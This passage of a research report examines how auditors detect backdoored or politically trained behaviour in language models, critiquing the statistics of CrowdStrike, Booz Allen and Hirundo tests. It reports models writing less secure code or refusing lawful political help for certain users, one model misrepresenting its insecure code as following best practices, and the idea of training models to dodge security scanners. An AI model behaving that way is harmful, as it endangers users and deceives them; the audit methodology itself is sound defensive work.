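- **Examples in the prompt.** The team put 16 correct answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one. Random chat helped too, so part of the effect may simply be that a long conversation weakens the censorship.
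- **Honesty fine-tuning.** The team trained the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects. With ten answers to each question, the smaller model's share of facts revealed rose from 26 to 73 percent.

None of these methods taught the models the facts, because the training examples did not mention the subjects. The first two also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty scores had been below 30 out of 100. In principle, neither needs access to the weights, but plain text completion needs control over the exact text that reaches the model. No method removed the false answers completely.

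Two techniques that had done well on models with planted behavior did badly here. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had revealed secrets in Anthropic's game, but here it made answers less honest than the models' normal ones. Sparse autoencoders had helped Anthropic's teams, but here they mostly found features that responded to particular words and revealed little beyond the words themselves. This is the best evidence so far that techniques that succeed in a game do not necessarily work on behavior that a developer trained in for its own reasons.

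Casademunt and colleagues found that models judged their own answers surprisingly well. When shown one of its answers as though another model had written it, a model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking the model directly whether it had just said anything false worked for Qwen3-32B, with more false alarms, but failed for the smaller model, which reported false statements more often after true answers than after false ones. An auditor could have a suspect model review its own code in the same way, though the study tested only political facts.

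As with other tests of censorship, the auditor knew what to ask about, and the team chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. The experiment therefore measures how well an auditor can extract information that the models are known to have.

### How far contest results carry over

Entrants in a contest know that something is hidden, so they keep looking. The astrophysicist found the Game of Life on the last day, after a month of failure. An auditor with no reason to suspect a backdoor would have stopped much earlier and reported a clean model. But knowing that something is hidden also encourages false alarms. In *Looking for backdoors*, even a model that answered "banana" with a stream of bananas seemed significant, because this was a backdoor challenge.

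Every model in the Jane Street puzzle had a backdoor, so participants did not have to decide whether one was present. The auditors in the UK game did have to decide this, and they could not do so reliably even with only five models.

Jane Street's entrants also had a trustworthy original for each model. As far as the published accounts show, every method that solved the warm-up or model 1 compared the model with its original. An auditor who gets a model straight from its developer has no such original. The auditor could compare it with an earlier release, but nearly every block of weights would probably differ, instead of half a percent of them. The astrophysicist ended by asking whether anyone could have solved the puzzle without the base models, and nobody has answered.

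In other respects the contest probably understates what a serious audit could do. Kruger worked evenings and weekends around a full-time job. The astrophysicist could not afford to run the exaggerated versions of the large models and spent a few hundred euros on rented computers without getting any results. The two friends did rent enough computing power to run GCG on a 671-billion-parameter model, and each search took under an hour. A cloud company or a government agency could run hundreds of such searches, routinely test every candidate on the original model, and pay people to work on it for months.

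More resources would help most with the problem Kruger ran into, since checking candidates against a clean model mainly takes computing power. They would help less with deciding what counts as strange. The two friends wrote that they had no principled way to tell a backdoor from a quirk or from a side effect of their own methods. Jane Street could settle the matter only because it had planted the backdoors itself.

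## Changing the user's identity or topic and comparing the answers

An auditor who has no trusted original version of a model can compare the model's own answers with each other. In differential prompting, the auditor sends the same task many times, changes one detail, such as who the user is, and checks whether the answers change. The method needs no access to the weights and works on a model of any size. It also measures the harm directly, whereas a probe shows only that the model can distinguish a defense contractor from other users.

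### How to set up the comparison

As in a drug trial, the auditor compares a model's answers to a prompt with and without one changed detail, keeping everything else equal. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind on two American models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each model got 1,055 programming puzzles, once with a neutral prompt and once with each of 18 descriptions of the user, which combined a nationality, a gender and a level of experience.

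The test task has to give the model a chance to show the harmful behavior. A static analysis tool found only 40 security issues in about 20,000 Gemini programs, with no pattern by type of user. But the programs solved algorithm puzzles, which rarely involve passwords or databases, so the experiment was unlikely to expose a model that writes less secure code for some people.

The control prompt needs to be chosen as carefully as the trigger. GPT-OSS-120B solved 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more puzzles with each of the 18 descriptions than with the neutral prompt, so the neutral prompt itself probably lowered the score. It produced 275 answers that ran out of space, compared with an average of about 203 for the other prompts. The published percentages are consistent with scoring over all 1,055 puzzles, so the unfinished answers probably counted as failures, which may explain part of the gap.

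A single blank control can also mislead because models react to trivial changes. One entrant in the Jane Street puzzle found that the system prompt "Hello." alone made a model's password check less secure. An auditor who suspects a reaction to Tibet should also try Portugal, an invented town and a few other places of no political interest. If the code gets worse for all of them, the model is reacting to having a location in the prompt.

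The placement of the detail also matters. Gupta and colleagues tried five placements, including a line of context before the task, the same line after it, and a block of structured data about the user. The model reacted most strongly when told that it was assisting a developer with a certain background, so they used that version. That was reasonable for finding an effect, but a real coding assistant is more likely to infer who its user is from file names or email addresses, so an auditor should put the detail there as well.

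Models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the auditor needs many answers per condition. For the same total number of answers, one answer to each of 250 tasks usually gives more information than five answers to each of 50 tasks, because answers to the same task tend to resemble each other.

Finally, whoever scores the answers should not know which condition produced them. Hiding the prompt may not be enough, because the answers themselves can reveal the condition. Gemini, for example, put a greeting suited to the user's culture, such as "Hola" or "Namaste", in about 65 percent of its final answers. Auditors need AI judges because nobody can read 30,000 programs by hand, and the wording around a piece of code can change a model's verdict on it. In the C and C++ tests in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 wrongly flagged 91 percent of safe samples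 with neutral wording and 57 percent with positive framing. Removing comments and greetings from the code before scoring it, and replacing any names that come from the prompt, would reduce this problem.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known use of the method on a Chinese model is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

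The team wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as an assistant that generates code, and the team added a context ("for a financial institution"), a political or geographic detail ("based in Taiwan", "run by Uyghurs"), both or neither. This made 121 configurations. The published list fits that total if the team combined 12 general contexts with 9 political or geographic details (counting "none" as an option in each group) and used 13 named organizations on their own. With five repeats, each model received 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

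An AI judge gave each answer a vulnerability score from 1 to 5. To check the judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers using the same criteria, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. Random errors would mostly obscure a real difference between conditions rather than create a false one, but errors that depend on the trigger words could create one. CrowdStrike does not report the judge's accuracy separately for prompts with and without trigger words, or whether the judge could see the system prompt.

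DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added details. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent of the code had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though the two figures give 43 percent. Mentioning Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or Uyghurs also made the code less secure.

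One task was to handle payment notifications for a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the program and read customer data in an insecure way, then claimed to have followed PayPal's best practices. When the prompt didn't mention the institution, the code was secure. The team then asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, and the model produced a working app whose administration page was open to anyone. It also built a website for a football fan club, but its flaws were less serious. These two website prompts differed in much more than one detail because the team had deliberately put several triggers in the Uyghur prompt.

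In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the whole task in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the weights without outside filters, so the model must have learned to refuse in training.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the company suggests that training to comply with them taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. The association could then have spread to unrelated work, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A policy brief by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, drew a more alarming conclusion, presenting the findings as a sign of growing threats of influence and espionage from Chinese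 open models.

### Could the Tibet result be chance?

CrowdStrike calls several of its differences statistically significant but reports no test, p-value or correction for the number of comparisons. The calculation below uses only CrowdStrike's published figures, but CrowdStrike did not perform it.

Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers. The baseline of 19 percent would be 47 or 48. The standard error, which measures how far a gap between two percentages typically strays by chance, is

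SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With *p*₁ = 0.272, *p*₂ = 0.19 and 250 answers on each side, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points. The gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. If the detail had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance roughly 3 percent of the time.

That would be decent evidence if Tibet had been the only detail tested, but the team compared 120 configurations with the baseline. Even if none had any effect, about six would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5 percent by the number of comparisons. Here it requires a p-value below about 0.0004, or a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, which corresponds to a vulnerability rate of about 33 percent. The Tibet result is far below that, and a result chosen for publication because it stands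 out is likely to overstate the true effect.

This calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The baseline is a single configuration.** If CrowdStrike pooled many neutral prompts, the baseline would be more precise. Even if it were known exactly, the p-value would be about 0.004, still ten times too high.
- **The answers are independent.** Five answers to one task are not, so 250 answers may carry the information of far fewer.
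- **The auditor had no prediction.** An auditor who named Tibet in advance as the one detail to test would not need the correction.

The second assumption ignores that every configuration used the same 50 tasks. Some tasks tend to produce flaws whatever the prompt, and comparing each task with itself across configurations removes that variation. Gupta and colleagues show how much this can help. Gemini solved 67.6 percent of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and 64.0 percent when the user was an Indian, non-binary junior developer. Treated as two separate samples, these rates differ by only 1.7 standard errors (p-value about 0.08).

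McNemar's test counts only the puzzles that the model solved with one prompt but not the other. Of these 118 puzzles, the model solved 78 only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with the description (p = 0.0007). This was the only one of the 18 descriptions for which the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Pairing by task could strengthen the Tibet result in the same way. If the detail affected every task similarly, the gap would pass the corrected test as long as differences between tasks accounted for at least about three-fifths of the variation. That is possible, and CrowdStrike could check it with the data it already has.

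The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. CrowdStrike's first results, which the Washington Post reported in September 2025, showed a higher flaw rate for ordinary requests. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, about 23 percent of standard answers were insecure or faulty, in tests that included industrial control systems. A request for a control system with no location is a closer match for the Tibet prompt than a request with no context. Against 23 percent, the gap shrinks to about 4 points, or 1.1 standard errors, although the September figure may use a different definition of a flaw.

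The evidence for other triggers is stronger. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a flaw rate of 42.1 percent for projects linked to the Islamic State. With 250 answers, that would easily pass the corrected test against a baseline of 23 percent. But the model refused 61 percent of those requests, and if only the remaining answers, about a hundred, contained code, the result would narrowly fail the test. The 45 percent refusal rate for Falun Gong is far too high to be chance if the model rarely refuses ordinary coding tasks. The refusals are therefore well established, but the effect on code for Tibet is uncertain from the published figures.

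### How many answers an audit needs

An auditor can work out the sample size in advance. The table assumes a baseline of 19 percent and gives the approximate number of answers per configuration for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, treating the answers as independent:

| Vulnerable answers with the changed detail | One comparison planned in advance | 120 comparisons with correction |
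|---|---|---|
| 39% | 80 | 190 |
| 27.2% | 410 | 1,000 |
| 22% | 2,800 | 6,900 |

CrowdStrike would have needed 121,000 prompts per model, four times what it sent, to collect 1,000 answers for each of 121 configurations. An auditor could use fewer prompts by using the first round only to choose which configurations to retest. The auditor could then collect 700 new answers for the control and for each of the ten configurations with the largest gaps. This would take about 7,700 more prompts and require a correction for only ten comparisons. The retest needs new answers because the gaps chosen from the first round look large partly by luck.

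Small effects take many samples to detect with either method. If a developer raised one customer's rate of vulnerable code from 19 to 22 percent, most audits of this size would miss it, yet the increase might still be a useful attack on a customer that generates a lot of code.

### The attempt to repeat the finding

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result by testing two of the company's prominent triggers and a control in four ways.

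First, they repeated the published design on a smaller scale, with 20 tasks, five answers to each, and an AI judge scoring from 1 to 5. They then replaced the score with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code allowed SQL injection. Next, they checked whether the triggers made the model worse at general coding. The model solved the problems normally and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the user's company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Finally, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test from Meta and CrowdStrike that uses static analysis instead of an AI judge. In all three security tests, they saw no noticeable difference in vulnerability between code from prompts with triggers and code from control prompts.

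Kroiz and Singh's baseline was also much higher than CrowdStrike's. With no trigger, their judge rated about 85 percent of the model's answers vulnerable, compared with 19 percent. A reader suggested that the tasks were too hard or the judge too strict, but after reading some of the answers concluded that the code really was that insecure. Kroiz and Singh counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable. CrowdStrike did not publish its cutoff, and a higher one could explain much of the difference.

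An effect is harder to detect when the baseline is high, because the rate has little room to rise. In CrowdStrike's Tibet result, the odds of a vulnerable answer rose by a factor of about 1.6. The same increase in odds would raise a baseline of 85 percent to only 90 percent, and a test with 100 answers per condition would detect that difference about one time in five. The 282 samples would have detected CrowdStrike's original gap about two times in three, assuming a similar baseline and 282 samples per condition. Failing to find the effect is therefore only mild evidence against it.

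Kroiz and Singh acknowledge that CrowdStrike's post left out many details of the experiment, that they have no security background, and that their failure may come from their own approach. The reader who had questioned the baseline also recommended a separate set of criteria for each task, which Kroiz and Singh had largely used in the yes-or-no version. If CrowdStrike had published its prompts, the answers and the judge's instructions, others could have rescored its data. An auditor whose findings might lead a government to ban a model should expect to publish these materials.

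### Comparing refusals

Refusals are easier to score than security flaws, and the differences can be much larger. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models respond when an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Four models were American, four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two were small open-weight models.

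The team wrote four requests on each of 18 subjects, such as pension reform and voting rules. Each request either supported or opposed the government, and either organized other people or only expressed an opinion. The team set every request in three places: China, a foreign democracy and an invented town. Only the city names and the name of the government changed, so a prompt about Beijing and Shanghai matched one about Washington and Atlanta almost word for word. That gives 18 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 prompts. The team also wrote 12 prompts about community activities with no political content.

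| Models | Refused when set in China | Foreign democracy | Invented town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The results for invented towns rule out a general reaction to place names by the Chinese models. Kimi helped organize a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The gap appeared in all four Chinese models and ranged from 38 points for Doubao to 79 for DeepSeek. These differences are too large for any correction for multiple comparisons to eliminate.

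The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, and an auditor who tested only Chinese models would have missed this. A difference-in-differences isolates what is distinctive about the Chinese models by subtracting the American models' gap from theirs. Here it is (86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0), or about 39 points.

Liu and colleagues used the same technique for two harder questions, and the answers were much weaker. They asked whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics or merely strict, by comparing harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones:

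(88.8 − 100.0) − (64.7 − 94.3) = 18.4 points

The first bracket is the Chinese models' refusal rate for political requests minus their rate for the others, and the second is the same for the American models. To see whether chance could produce 18.4 points, the team tried all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight models "Chinese". About a quarter of the labelings gave a result at least as large (p = 0.243). Two American models that often complied with political requests, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accounted for most of the effect, and without them it fell to −0.9 points. Eight models are too few to support a claim about countries, even with thousands of prompts.

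The other question was whether the Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to organize people. They refused 59.7 percent of political requests that involved organizing others and 32.6 percent of those that only expressed an opinion, and they often refused even when the organizing supported the government. Organizing therefore raised refusals by 27.1 points for political requests, compared with about 8 points for non-political ones, such as a community event. The difference-in-differences is 18.8 points, with a p-value of 0.037 if the subjects are the independent units and 0.26 if the four models are. The first p-value supports a claim about these four models, and the second is the relevant one for Chinese models in general.

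Two AI reviewers classified each answer. Human coders checked 480 of the answers without knowing the AI labels and agreed closely with them. In the human-coded sample, the refusal rates were 77.3 percent for China and 21.6 percent for foreign settings.

As in Frank's tests, counting only refusals misses a lot. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the refusal gap between China and foreign settings dropped from 62 points to 18. But 23 percent of the answers to political requests gave only hedged or partial help, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting those answers as failures to help widened the gap to 32 points. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nine models that process images and text. Asking in Chinese made all nine, including those from outside China, 3 to 26 points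 more likely to present events as the Chinese state does, without a matching rise in refusals.

Small samples can also produce false patterns. Frank first screened 46 models with eight prompts on subjects sensitive in China and eight matching prompts about the West. Eight models seemed to censor the Western subjects more, but that pattern disappeared with 32 prompts of each kind.

Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's own filter as refusals. That is right for a customer of the online service, but anyone planning to host the weights would need to repeat the test on the weights alone.

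### Triggers the auditor does not think of

Someone listed every detail in these experiments in advance. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political biases it tested were "to some extent" easy to anticipate, and anyone who follows Chinese politics would have listed Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong. Such a list would not have included a starting board for the Game of Life, the trigger in one of Jane Street's models, and collecting more answers per configuration would not have revealed it. Differential prompting can find predictable sensitivities, whether planted or not, but it will almost certainly miss an arbitrary secret phrase, for the same reason that random test prompts do.

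Even when auditors can predict each detail that might trigger a backdoor, they may struggle to test every combination. Testing each detail separately could miss a backdoor that requires a particular company, a particular tool and a date after 2027. CrowdStrike's list appears to pair 12 contexts with 9 political details, which makes 108 combinations. Adding ten possible years would make 1,080, and collecting 250 answers for each would take 270,000 prompts.

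The auditor also has to guess the payload, at least roughly. A team that scores code for vulnerabilities would miss a model recommending a compromised software package to one customer, and a team that counts refusals would miss worse code. Saving the raw answers lets the auditor score them later for other behaviors.

Candidate triggers can also come from other methods, such as Microsoft's scanner and comparisons of weights. Most of these candidates are false leads. A good way to find the ones that change the model's behavior is to use each as the changed detail in a prompt, with neutral strings of the same length as controls.

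## Scanning large samples of generated code for vulnerabilities

An experiment that varies the user's identity can produce tens of thousands of programs, and its result depends on how the auditor decides which of them are insecure. The auditor can run a static analysis tool, ask a language model to judge the code, attack the running program, or have people read the code. Each method makes mistakes that can hide a real difference between two groups of programs or create a false one.

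### What each method misses

Static analysis tools, or scanners, require the fewest resources. Bandit and Semgrep look for known risky patterns, such as a call to an outdated encryption function. CodeQL can also follow data through a program, for example from a web form to a database command. Scanners don't run the program or take its purpose into account, so they tend to miss flaws such as an administration page that never checks who is requesting it.

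Different scanners also give different results for the same code. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) had ten models answer 84 prompts for C and C++ programs and ran three scanners on the code. CodeQL found 37 types of flaw, Snyk Code found 10 and CodeShield found 3. When the system prompt described the model as good at writing secure code, CodeQL found fewer types (29) but Snyk Code found more (12), so whether the instruction seemed to help depended on the scanner. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but the differences in results come largely from the scanners, which cover different flaws. CodeQL can examine C and C++ code only if it compiles, so a model that writes more broken programs may look safer.

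Attacking the running program gives the most convincing evidence of a vulnerability. BaxBench, a public benchmark, starts each web application in an isolated container and tries ready-made attacks on it. This method misses any flaw that nobody has written an attack for. An application that does not start will also look secure, so the auditor has to check that each program works too.

Human reviewers can consider what a program is for, but they apply different standards. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), two experienced software engineers labeled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on 33, compared with about 23 expected by chance. One labeled 20 programs insecure and the other 33. If an audit had assigned one engineer the code generated for American users and the other equally good code generated for everyone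 else, it could have found a false 26-point gap in the share of insecure programs.

An AI judge applies the same instructions to every program. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with one engineer on 37 of the 50 programs and with the other on 36, so it was about as reliable as a single expert. But comments or greetings around the code can sway a judge, and may differ between the groups.

### How well scanner alerts match real flaws

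Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on code from three open-weight models and compared the alerts with a separate verdict on each program. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three, counting only programs that worked:

| Benchmark | Source of the verdict | Programs that were insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
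| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | Live attacks | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | AI judge | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

Many of the flaws that SecEvalPlus covers have no recognizable pattern in the code, and the scanners missed nearly all of them. On RiskyPy, which includes only tasks where scanners had raised alerts, they caught most insecure programs but, judging by the published figures, also flagged about 86 percent of the secure ones. On BaxBench, flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable than the rest. The most common alert was for accepting connections from any address, which the task required.

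These errors can hide a trigger's effect. If a scanner flags a share *d* of insecure programs and a share *f* of secure ones, then

change in alert rate = (*d* − *f*) × change in the true rate of insecure programs

If a trigger raised the share of insecure programs by 20 percentage points, then based on the figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the alert rate would rise by only 0.4 points on SecEvalPlus and 1.5 points on RiskyPy, and would fall by 0.7 points on BaxBench. This assumes the extra flaws resemble the existing ones. A scanner would do much better if the trigger added a flaw that the scanner has a rule for.

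Alerts can also disappear while the flaws remain. Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways to guide the models' code with scanner alerts. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but by the judge's assessment, security improved significantly in only 2. A developer who wanted to hide flaws could presumably train a model to avoid alerts from popular scanners while keeping the flaws.

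### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese coding models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks. Four tasks were to write a new program, such as a login system or an internal administration console. Three were to add a feature to existing code, and one was to do a security audit of an application with ten planted flaws.

The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, then added one of 27 endings. One was blank, one was "for a United States federal agency", and others named a Chinese government agency, a Falun Gong organization or one of four harmless customers, such as a football fan club. Some experiments replaced the ending with a longer description of an engineer and their employer. The team ran the tests in English and Mandarin but has published findings only for English.

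According to the technical appendix, the study made 3,389 test runs and scored 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. A source at the firm told Fox News that analysts used automated checks and manual verification to count common flaws such as hard-coded passwords, SQL injection risks and outdated encryption. These are the published changes when the customer was the US government, with the refusal rates on tasks touching on subjects that are sensitive in China:

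| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusal rate on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Although Booz Allen saw no backdoors in the code and has no proof of intent, it recommends that the United States ban untrusted models, including the Chinese ones it tested, from government and critical infrastructure. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject because its report also promotes its tools and expertise for evaluating foreign models.

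### How far the published figures support the headline

The 130 percent figure may come from a single task. Booz Allen prints the administration console prompt beside the chart as an example, and Help Net Security presents the figure as the result of that task. The firm does not specify whether the chart covers the other tasks. If it covers only that one, the figure compares at most 15 programs with 15 others, because no test had more than 15 repeats.

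Many tests must have had far fewer runs. Five models, eight tasks, 27 endings and two languages make 2,160 combinations, so 3,389 runs would average about 1.6 each, even before counting the longer descriptions. The 1,016 scored runs average about 200 per model across all conditions. The appendix stresses that each condition needs enough runs to average out random variation, but it gives no run count for any condition, no margin of error and no significance test.

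A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the score were a simple count of flaws, with an average of 1.5 per program when the prompt names no customer. If flaws occur independently, the standard error of the gap between two averages *m*₁ and *m*₂, each from *n* programs, is

SE = √((*m*₁ + *m*₂)/*n*)

With 15 programs per condition, Qwen3-Coder's increase would be 3.4 standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance. With five programs, it would be about 2 standard errors, which is borderline. Even with 15 programs, MiniMax's 20 percent increase would be 0.6 standard errors and DeepSeek's 5 percent increase would be 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent increase, the team would need about 290 programs per condition, more than it scored for each model in the whole study.

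On these assumptions, the claim that three of four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government depends mostly on one model. Claude's 18 percent decrease is nearly as large as MiniMax's increase, so either identity affects the American model too or random variation alone can produce changes of this size.

Results for the four harmless customers would help settle the question, but Booz Allen has not published them. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote far more flaws for a football fan club, the increase would not be specific to the US government.

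Another problem with the longer descriptions is that the neutral engineer gets no security guidance, while the American one works on classified systems, follows federal security standards and takes pride in hardened code. Comparing the American engineer with the Chinese one would be fairer, since both descriptions call for secure code, but the firm has not published that comparison either. The appendix indicates that the headline figures use the short endings, although the chart's title refers to a "persona".

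### Refusals in the chart and in the text

Booz Allen also wrote twenty prompts about building or auditing tools for US agencies, some involving China and others Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese company's model refused the China version and complied with the Russia version "in all cases". This contradicts the chart, which shows that DeepSeek refused only 8 percent of the sensitive tasks.

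Averaging over both versions would not explain the difference. The published list has eleven prompts about China and nine about Russia, so a model that refused every China prompt and no Russia prompt would have a refusal rate of 55 percent. Qwen3-Coder's 54 percent is close to that, but MiniMax's 80 percent is too high and the other two models' rates are too low. Two of the China prompts, for a whistleblower application and a Uyghur communications tool, have no Russian counterpart in the list.

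Some of the 2,373 unscored runs, which Booz Allen attributes to refusals, were probably audits or refusal tests that produced no new program. The five models refused an average of only 35 percent of tasks that the firm had chosen for their sensitivity, yet 70 percent of all runs went unscored.

The models' written reasoning may be more informative than the averages. In one test, MiniMax quoted a rule against military assistance, then wrote the code anyway, with six references to nonexistent software packages. This supports the idea that safety training can also affect code quality. But the prompt concerned missile telemetry, so the rule could have applied to any country's military.

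### What outside experts made of it

Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, one of two researchers Fox News asked about the study, considered its stronger claims "not fully supported as presented". He argued that the prompts contained political and institutional keywords that a real government employee would be unlikely to use, and that the evidence did not establish a cause or justify conclusions about Chinese models in general. The firm replied that adding specific context is best practice in such tests.

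Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at RAND, found the study credible and its results unsurprising. He answered the objection about artificial prompts by pointing out that a coding agent reads the files it works on, and a license notice at the top of a file may name the company or agency that owns the code. But he thought it implausible that Chinese developers had deliberately installed these triggers. He suspected they were a side effect of political training, and he expected the difference in security to be small in practice.

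How the team accessed the models is also unclear. Booz Allen's report lists both online services and locally hosted copies, but a company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. If so, the providers' instructions or filters may have affected the results.

### Another test of Qwen3-Coder

The security company Hirundo avoided that problem by running the weights itself. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how the company had the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. The service stores a secret for each user. The task and the attacks came from BaxBench, and an application counted as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

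The 19 percent increase that Arghire reported for US defense contractors was relative to a Chinese defense contractor. The Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the underlying rates of vulnerable code as 70 percent for the American contractor and 59 percent for the Chinese one.

With 190 applications for each customer, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least this large about 2 percent of the time. That would be statistically significant for a single comparison planned in advance, but it is not quite significant after correction for the three gaps that Luria reports, which include a higher rate of leaked secrets for a Hong Kong democracy group. Each application came from the same request, so the result might not hold for other kinds of software.

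The gap also seems much smaller than Booz Allen's 130 percent. If flaws occur independently, a rise from 59 to 70 percent in the share of hackable applications corresponds to about 35 percent more flaws per application. A 130 percent increase in flaws would have made about 87 percent of applications hackable. This comparison is rough because the two studies compared the American customer with different controls and may have used different versions of the model.

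Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Luria reports that all three gaps disappeared. This is consistent with political training having caused the gaps. But with 190 applications per customer, a measured gap of zero is still compatible with a true gap of nearly 10 points. Hirundo also sells this kind of modification.

### How much a trivial change can matter

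Sternfeld and colleagues tested many trivial changes to prompts, including the stray letter that made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a security check. They used CWEval, a benchmark that separately tests whether each program works and whether it is secure. For each token in a prompt, they made 18 variants by replacing one character, three characters or the whole token.

Changes of this kind could make Qwen3-Coder's code either less or more secure. In one task, altering the sample inputs and outputs led the model to drop a check on user input, which would let an attacker send requests to other servers. In another, altering a mention of "user ID" led it to add a similar check. At most positions in a prompt, only a few of the 18 variants had any effect, so the exact wording of a change mattered as well as its location.

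Those results came from a temperature of zero. To check whether random sampling cancelled out the effects, the team also generated ten programs for each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. They compared each variant with the original using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent. Some trivial changes still had significant effects in every combination of model and programming language.

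A longer prompt such as "for a US federal agency" could therefore change the code because of its wording alone. Collecting more programs does not remove this effect:

total variance of a measured gap = variance from wording + variance from sampling

Suppose a trigger raises the share of insecure programs from 19 to 27 percent, and harmless phrases typically shift the share by 4 points in either direction. With 250 programs per condition, sampling adds about 3.7 points of uncertainty. The two sources combine to about 5.5 points, so the 8-point gap is only 1.5 times the total noise. Even with unlimited programs, the gap would be only twice the noise from wording. A standard significance test would then give overwhelming evidence of a difference, but many harmless phrases could also produce that difference.

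Sternfeld and colleagues changed the task rather than the description of the customer, so identity tests could be more or less noisy than theirs. Qwen3-Coder was the most stable of their three main models. If Booz Allen tested a similar version, wording noise alone is less likely to explain its 130 percent figure.

### A design that could point to deliberate insertion

A better test would give the model the same tasks for every customer and compare the results task by task. BaxBench's 84 Python tasks would be a reasonable start, because its attacks run automatically and do not depend on a scanner's rules. The auditor would record whether each program works and whether an attack succeeds, which could help separate a planted flaw from a general decline in quality. An attacker wants the victim to use the code, so a planted flaw should leave it working normally, whereas a model that is less helpful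 to some customers may also make more ordinary mistakes.

The control should be a large set of harmless customers. The auditor could write 40 phrases of similar length and form, such as "for a regional library network" or "for a Portuguese shipping company", and measure how much each changes the code. If *b* of *K* harmless phrases cause at least as large an increase as the suspected trigger, the p-value is

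*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *K*)

With 40 phrases, a trigger that ranked above all of them would have a p-value of about 0.024. With Booz Allen's four harmless customers, the p-value could never fall below 0.2. Generating five programs for each task and customer would produce 84 × 41 × 5 = 17,220 programs, fewer than CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts per model.

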